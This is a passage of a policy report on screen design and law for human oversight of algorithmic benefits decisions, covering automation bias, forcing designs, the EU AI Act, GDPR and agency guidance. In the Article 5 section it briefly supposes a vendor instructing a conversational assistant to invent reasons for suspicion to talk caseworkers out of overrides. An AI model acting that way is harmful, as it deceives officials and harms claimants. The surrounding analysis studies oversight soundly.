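The studies of screen designs provide even less evidence about how responsible people feel. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants about trust, preference, difficulty and complexity; Ghosh and colleagues about workload, confidence and helpfulness; Chen and colleagues about satisfaction and trust; and Warren and colleagues about confidence, usefulness and trust. None of these measures shows whether participants felt that the final decision was their own. A forcing design could reduce errors without changing how responsible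 people feel, or it could make them feel more responsible for the errors they still make.

### Prompts that give reasons for doubt

People using familiar tools can often see when something is wrong. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding their breath and pauses the scan because the image will be inaccurate. A risk score usually looks the same whether the data behind it are sound or corrupted, so the user can't tell when to doubt it. Two proposed designs are meant to provide that warning.

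A reflection machine asks the user questions about a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe medical versions that ask why the system made the recommendation, point out inconsistent data or suggest a less likely diagnosis. On the benefits screen, the machine might ask, "What else could explain this deposit?"

A defeater gives the user a specific reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to distrust the information behind the output, such as "This wage record is four months old". A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer, such as "The claimant's latest payslip is below the income limit". Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because they count directly against the recommendation.

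Even a caseworker who has read the payslip and still trusts the score might heed a warning from the software, because she already regards the software as an authority. But if the software usually warns her about doubtful claims, the same trust may lead her to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a score is sound, just as the students in the cockpit experiment missed events that their aid failed to announce.

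Jovchevski et al. and Buijsman et al. argue for these designs on philosophical grounds and report no experiment in which either design reduced wrong acceptances. The closest tests of reflection machines here are the reflective questions in the diabetes experiment and the what-if questions about writing plans, and neither showed a clear benefit. The uncertainty explanations in the fact-checking study resemble defeaters because they pointed to conflicts in the evidence. But participants found explanations helpful particularly when the AI was right or highly confident, when a warning is least needed.

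### When thinking becomes clicking

Critics can reasonably object that staff will learn to click through any extra step. A caseworker who is asked "What else could explain this deposit?" may think about it the first time, but after seeing the question two hundred times, she may type "nothing" without reading it to the end.

Hospital software gives some evidence for this worry. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so the doctors were often right to dismiss them. But people who see many useless warnings can learn to ignore useful ones. The required explanations in Allegheny seem to have become a chore in much the same way.

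Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines could become a formality and that users could ignore defeaters if shown too many. They suggest asking unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the user has written. This would make stock answers harder to reuse, but it would also take longer. They warn that after long use, the user and the system may adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge the user.

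The experiments were too short to show whether the designs' effects last. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts either. An agency could find out by planting wrong recommendations in a training system and tracking how many its staff accept over several months.

Some steps are probably harder to complete out of habit than others. A caseworker can dismiss a warning without reading it, but she can't automatically agree with a recommendation that is still hidden. She could still choose "continue" as her provisional answer every time and then switch to whatever the software recommends, but the agency would see that pattern in its records. It couldn't tell from a click on "I have considered the evidence" whether an official had been careful.

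### A different screen for the caseworker

A revised benefits screen would open with the income records and the claimant's own account, without a risk label. It would ask whether the payment should continue, with neither answer preselected. After the caseworker recorded a provisional answer, the screen would show the recommendation and any document that contradicts it. She could then keep or change her answer, and either choice would require an equally short reason. Independent reviewers would check a random sample of decisions for accuracy without seeing the risk score, and she would know about these checks in advance.

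Hiding the recommendation at first and holding staff accountable for accuracy have the best experimental support. The contrary document is a reasonable addition, but its effect is much less certain. I would leave out the reflective questions, which take time and have not yet shown a clear benefit.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For a benefits agency, those might be the claims the software recommends stopping. But if only those claims opened without a recommendation, caseworkers would soon learn that a missing recommendation meant "stop". The agency would have to withhold the recommendation on some unflagged claims too, which would also help it find errors the software had missed.

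In the earlier example of 100 flagged claims, caseworkers accepted 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 78 of the 80 right ones. If forcing reduced both figures in the same proportions as in the choice of ingredient, they would accept about 9 wrong recommendations and 73 right ones. Three more families would keep money they were entitled to, and about five more payments would continue when they should have stopped. These proportions come from a task about carbohydrates and can't predict results in a benefits office, but the example shows why an agency has to decide how to weigh the two errors. A family whose payment is wrongly stopped can lose its home within weeks, while the agency can often recover an overpayment later.

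## Design rules in law and professional guidance

A benefits agency could adopt the revised screen voluntarily, but few laws would require it to. Legislators have treated manipulative screens and automated decisions as separate problems. Rules on dark patterns mostly protect shoppers and users of online platforms, who are making decisions for themselves. People such as benefit claimants are protected by rules on human oversight, but these contain little about what a caseworker's screen may look like.

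### Consumer law and the caseworker

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, or otherwise impair their ability "to make free and informed decisions". It mentions giving some choices more prominence than others, as a preselected "Stop payment" option does. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public. A benefits agency's internal software doesn't do that, so Article 25 doesn't cover it.

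Some regulators already require companies to make opposing choices equally easy. In January 2022, the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. California's privacy regulations require "symmetry in choice", under which the path to the more private option can't be "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to the less private one. A similar rule for benefits software would prohibit a design that opens a text box only when the caseworker continues a payment.

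Privacy law can favour refusal because visitors need protection from tracking. A benefits law could likewise require more effort to stop a payment than to continue it, since wrongly stopping a payment usually does more damage. The choice is harder at a child welfare hotline, because an unnecessary investigation harms a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger. Requiring equal effort for either decision is therefore a reasonable starting point, but legislators might want to depart from it where one mistake is clearly worse.

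In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Commission's claims that it had enrolled customers in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. In contrast, a caseworker who uses benefits software and the claimant whose case it assesses have bought nothing from the software's vendor.

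Advocacy groups have tried to use consumer law against vendors that sell software to governments. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) cites a 2024 complaint in which three groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte Consulting over its benefits software. To act on such a complaint, the Commission would have to accept that software bought by a government can injure people as consumers.

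The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act is unlikely to close the gap. The plans cover dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions, all in dealings between businesses and consumers. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country and its vendor trained the risk model on past claims. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke them. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to remain aware of automation bias.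 Under Article 26, the office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties would apply to the caseworker's screen, but it isn't clear that they would change it. The vendor could argue that "Continue payment" is an override, and add a warning about automation bias. A claimant's lawyer could reply that oversight isn't effective if the screen discourages it. The lawyer has the better reading, since Article 14 mentions interface tools, but the text has no rule on defaults, or on whether each option must take equal effort, that would settle the argument.

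A court is unlikely to settle it soon, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties, which were due to apply from August 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changed significantly.

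These duties would not apply to several of the systems in earlier cases. The Act covers software that infers its outputs from data or models, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It probably wouldn't cover a European copy of IPIC, the Home Office's rule-based tool, although that tool's screen could encourage over-reliance just as easily. Software that performs only a preparatory task can also avoid the high-risk category if it doesn't profile people, and a vendor might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, which leaves the laws of war and non-binding texts such as the ICRC's recommendations.

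### Could the ban on manipulation apply?

Article 5 of the AI Act is more promising in one respect, because it covers harm to people other than the person manipulated, which most definitions of a dark pattern do not. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort a person's behaviour, where this leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken and is likely to cause significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons". The ban could therefore cover a screen that manipulates a caseworker and harms a claimant.

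Two of the other conditions are harder to meet. An AI system has to deploy the technique, and a vendor could argue that the preselected button is ordinary code around the model. The technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, which is harder to show when the caseworker can see the selected answer and change it. The harm must also be significant, and a family's lost rent money would probably qualify.

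Proving intent may be the biggest obstacle. According to the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm, but the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. A claimant would therefore need evidence of the vendor's intent, and such evidence rarely becomes public.

A conversational assistant could fall more clearly within Article 5's ban than an ordinary default or text box. If a vendor instructed the assistant to talk caseworkers out of overrides by inventing reasons for suspicion, the deception would come from the AI itself. A lawyer could try to argue that an ordinary default or text box breaches Article 5, but the article is a poor basis for a standard on how to design them.

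### What counts as meaningful involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the benefits office. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows exceptions, with safeguards that can include human intervention and a chance to contest the result. An agency may try to avoid the article by having an official review the software's output before a decision is made, so whether the article applies depends largely on what that official does.

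In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human oversight of automated decisions must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision". The European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors the EU's own institutions, similarly argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a reviewer who lacks the time, information or power to intervene doesn't provide real oversight.

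The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Claimants could use the same reasoning against a benefits agency whose staff nearly always follow the risk label. They wouldn't have to show that the label was wrong, because Article 22 concerns whether a person or a system makes the decision. A high acceptance rate is poor evidence of over-reliance, but it could be useful evidence in such a case.

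In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the equivalent rule so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's guidance on AI requires reviewers to be active, to consider all the available information and to have real influence over the result. The ICO also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. This last test is the most useful of the tests for judging an interface because it requires evidence of what reviewers did.

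Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, and sorts them into four levels by their likely impact. Software may decide alone at the lower levels, but at the two highest "the final decision must be made by a human". Departments must also publish an impact assessment, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. The directive's coverage is broader than the AI Act's because it includes rule-based tools, but it may not cover the immigration department's Chinook tool if, as the department maintains, Chinook only displays applications.

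A caseworker who confirms a preselected answer with one click has made the final decision in the sense of the Canadian rule, yet could fail the ICO's test. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more precise way to find out what is missing. They propose that an effective overseer needs four things:

- Causal power over the system and its effects. A pseudo-choice provides none.
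- Epistemic access, meaning that she can find out what she needs to know. A label with its reasons two menus away makes this difficult.
- Self-control. Exhaustion or a five o'clock deadline can prevent her from acting on her own judgement.
- Fitting intentions. She has to want to catch errors, which she may not if her manager rewards only closed claims.

An agency can meet the legal requirement for authority with a sentence in a job description, but these conditions depend on both the software and the workplace. They also concern only the overseer. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional, and argues that it matters just as much whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

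### Guidance for benefits agencies

*Rethinking the Loop* comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. It draws on a workshop with officials, advocates, technical experts and people who receive benefits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research doesn't establish which oversight techniques work in benefits offices, so they advise agencies to experiment and monitor the results.

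They recommend that the screen show staff the claimant's original data, the factors behind the system's recommendation, the weight given to each factor and the system's confidence level. Agencies should test different orders for presenting information, including having staff form their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. Training should avoid describing the software as if it had a mind.

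The report has no rule that accepting and overriding a recommendation must take equal effort. If staff have to justify departures from the system's recommendation, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask only that the agency document this requirement clearly. The hypothetical benefits office could comply by describing its one-sided text box in a manual. The report also recommends measures that would make overriding easier in practice, such as enough time for each case and incentives that don't reward speed.

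Their best proposals go beyond individual decisions. If software regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the system instead of expecting caseworkers to override it each time. A sudden fall in overrides should prompt an investigation. If a backlog prevents staff from reviewing the software's outputs in time, the agency should consider presuming that claimants are eligible. This presumption is also a default, but it places the burden of the delay on the agency that caused it.

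### Guidance for aid organisations

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), which the UK government funded, sets out the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI, a framework for humanitarian work. The framework is based on three rights for people affected by AI-influenced decisions: to know that automation is involved, to understand how it shapes the decision, and to contest the result.

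Organisations first place each use of AI in one of three tiers. Summarising internal notes would usually fall in the lowest tier. Software that directly affects people's access to assistance belongs in the highest, where the organisation must involve affected communities in the design. Unless an error would have only minor consequences, staff should treat the output as a recommendation for a human expert to evaluate. A project should pause, change or stop if nobody can say who is accountable for it, or if people have no accessible way to challenge it.

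The main record is a "Transparency Card", which the organisation publishes before the system goes live. It covers the system's purpose, data, risks and test results, and names the person with the authority to pause or stop the system. As a test of accessibility, McElhinney and colleagues suggest that a frontline worker should be able to share the card with someone during a routine conversation. Such a card would have been more useful to helpdesk workers in Lebanon than a script. But it describes the whole system, so a refused family would still need the reasons for its own result.

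The framework also covers features that arrive in software updates, the problem Coppi found in aid agencies. Any update to the model should trigger a new assessment, and contracts should require suppliers to announce changes. Donors should look for warning signs, including override rates that never vary, though they would have to examine individual cases to find out why.

None of this is compulsory. Organisations currently assess and approve their own systems, although a group separate from the project team should sign them off. McElhinney and colleagues have not yet set up the independent audit body they plan, and they concede that internal processes "cannot verify themselves".

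### How well the principles have been tested

Together, the laws and guidance suggest six principles for a decision screen. "Tested" in the table means that an experiment has compared how often people made wrong decisions with and without the design, even if the participants weren't officials.

| Principle | Where it appears | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement before the recommendation | CDT report | Fewer wrong acceptances among volunteers | Tested |
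| Visible reasons and uncertainty | AI Act, CDT report | Expressions of doubt helped, but explanations increased over-reliance in the loan experiment | Partly tested |
| Real authority to override | AI Act, ICO guidance, SAFE AI | Allegheny staff rejected some false warnings, but nobody varied their authority | Partly tested |
| Equal effort to accept and reject | Consumer privacy rules | None of the experiments on advice varied it | Untested |
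| Records of who decided what | AI Act, SAFE AI | Accountability for accuracy reduced errors in a simulator, but nobody tested records alone | Untested |
| A route of appeal | GDPR, Canadian directive, SAFE AI | No comparison of officials' errors with and without one | Untested |

Showing reasons is among the most common requirements, although the evidence for it is mixed. It is still worth requiring, because a claimant can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. But an agency shouldn't assume that the same explanation will also make the caseworker more careful.

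Records and appeals are also worthwhile even if they don't improve the caseworker's first decision, because they help to correct it later. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically and gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer a hearing before they end someone's welfare payments.

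An appeal can also repeat the original mistake. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that hearing officers often defer to the software, or can't reach a different result because its score has replaced the criteria they would otherwise apply. The appeal screen, like the caseworker's, should therefore open with the claimant's evidence.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that such policies can do harm even when agencies follow them. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which research suggests people do badly.

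If people can't provide the oversight that a rule requires, the rule makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use, because the agency can promise that a person will check every result. It also shifts blame from the officials who bought the tool and the company that built it to the staff who use it. The law then helps create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Green proposes instead that before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review that case and could reject it.

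In the CDT report, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite Green's article for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces harm, which is close to the opposite of his conclusion. Elsewhere they cite it accurately on the limits of oversight, and their advice to consider first whether an algorithm is appropriate is close to his own.

One could argue that removing people from these decisions would be worse. Michigan's fully automated fraud findings were wrong about twice as often as those with some staff involvement, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The Allegheny records are better evidence that officials can catch some errors, at least when they have information the software lacks.

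People also seem to prefer having a human involved. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed 223 people a scenario in which a city looked for illegal holiday rentals using either software alone or software with a person. Participants rated the combination as more capable and more benevolent, and those who saw the decision-maker as more capable also tended to consider the process fairer. Two earlier studies, one by some of the same researchers, found no significant difference in perceived fairness between the two arrangements.

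The participants judged a description, so the study can't show that the official made better decisions. It could even support Green's worry, because if adding an official makes a process seem more trustworthy whether or not she catches any errors, an agency can gain public confidence from oversight that doesn't work.

The reply also partly misses Green's point, because he doesn't propose letting software decide alone. An agency that couldn't show its oversight worked would have to find another safeguard or do without the tool. More seriously, his own remedy could also legitimise bad tools. Elected politicians sometimes want a system because it is harsh, and ICE removed the option to recommend release to match a president's orders. A flawed tool that had passed a public vote might be harder to challenge than one an agency had bought quietly.

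Green's demand for evidence is still the most useful part of his proposal, and agencies could adopt it without new institutions. Before buying the risk software, the benefits office would have caseworkers try it on old claims whose correct outcomes were known. If they accepted 12 of the software's 20 wrong recommendations, as in the earlier example, the office would have to publish that figure and explain why it considered the oversight good enough.
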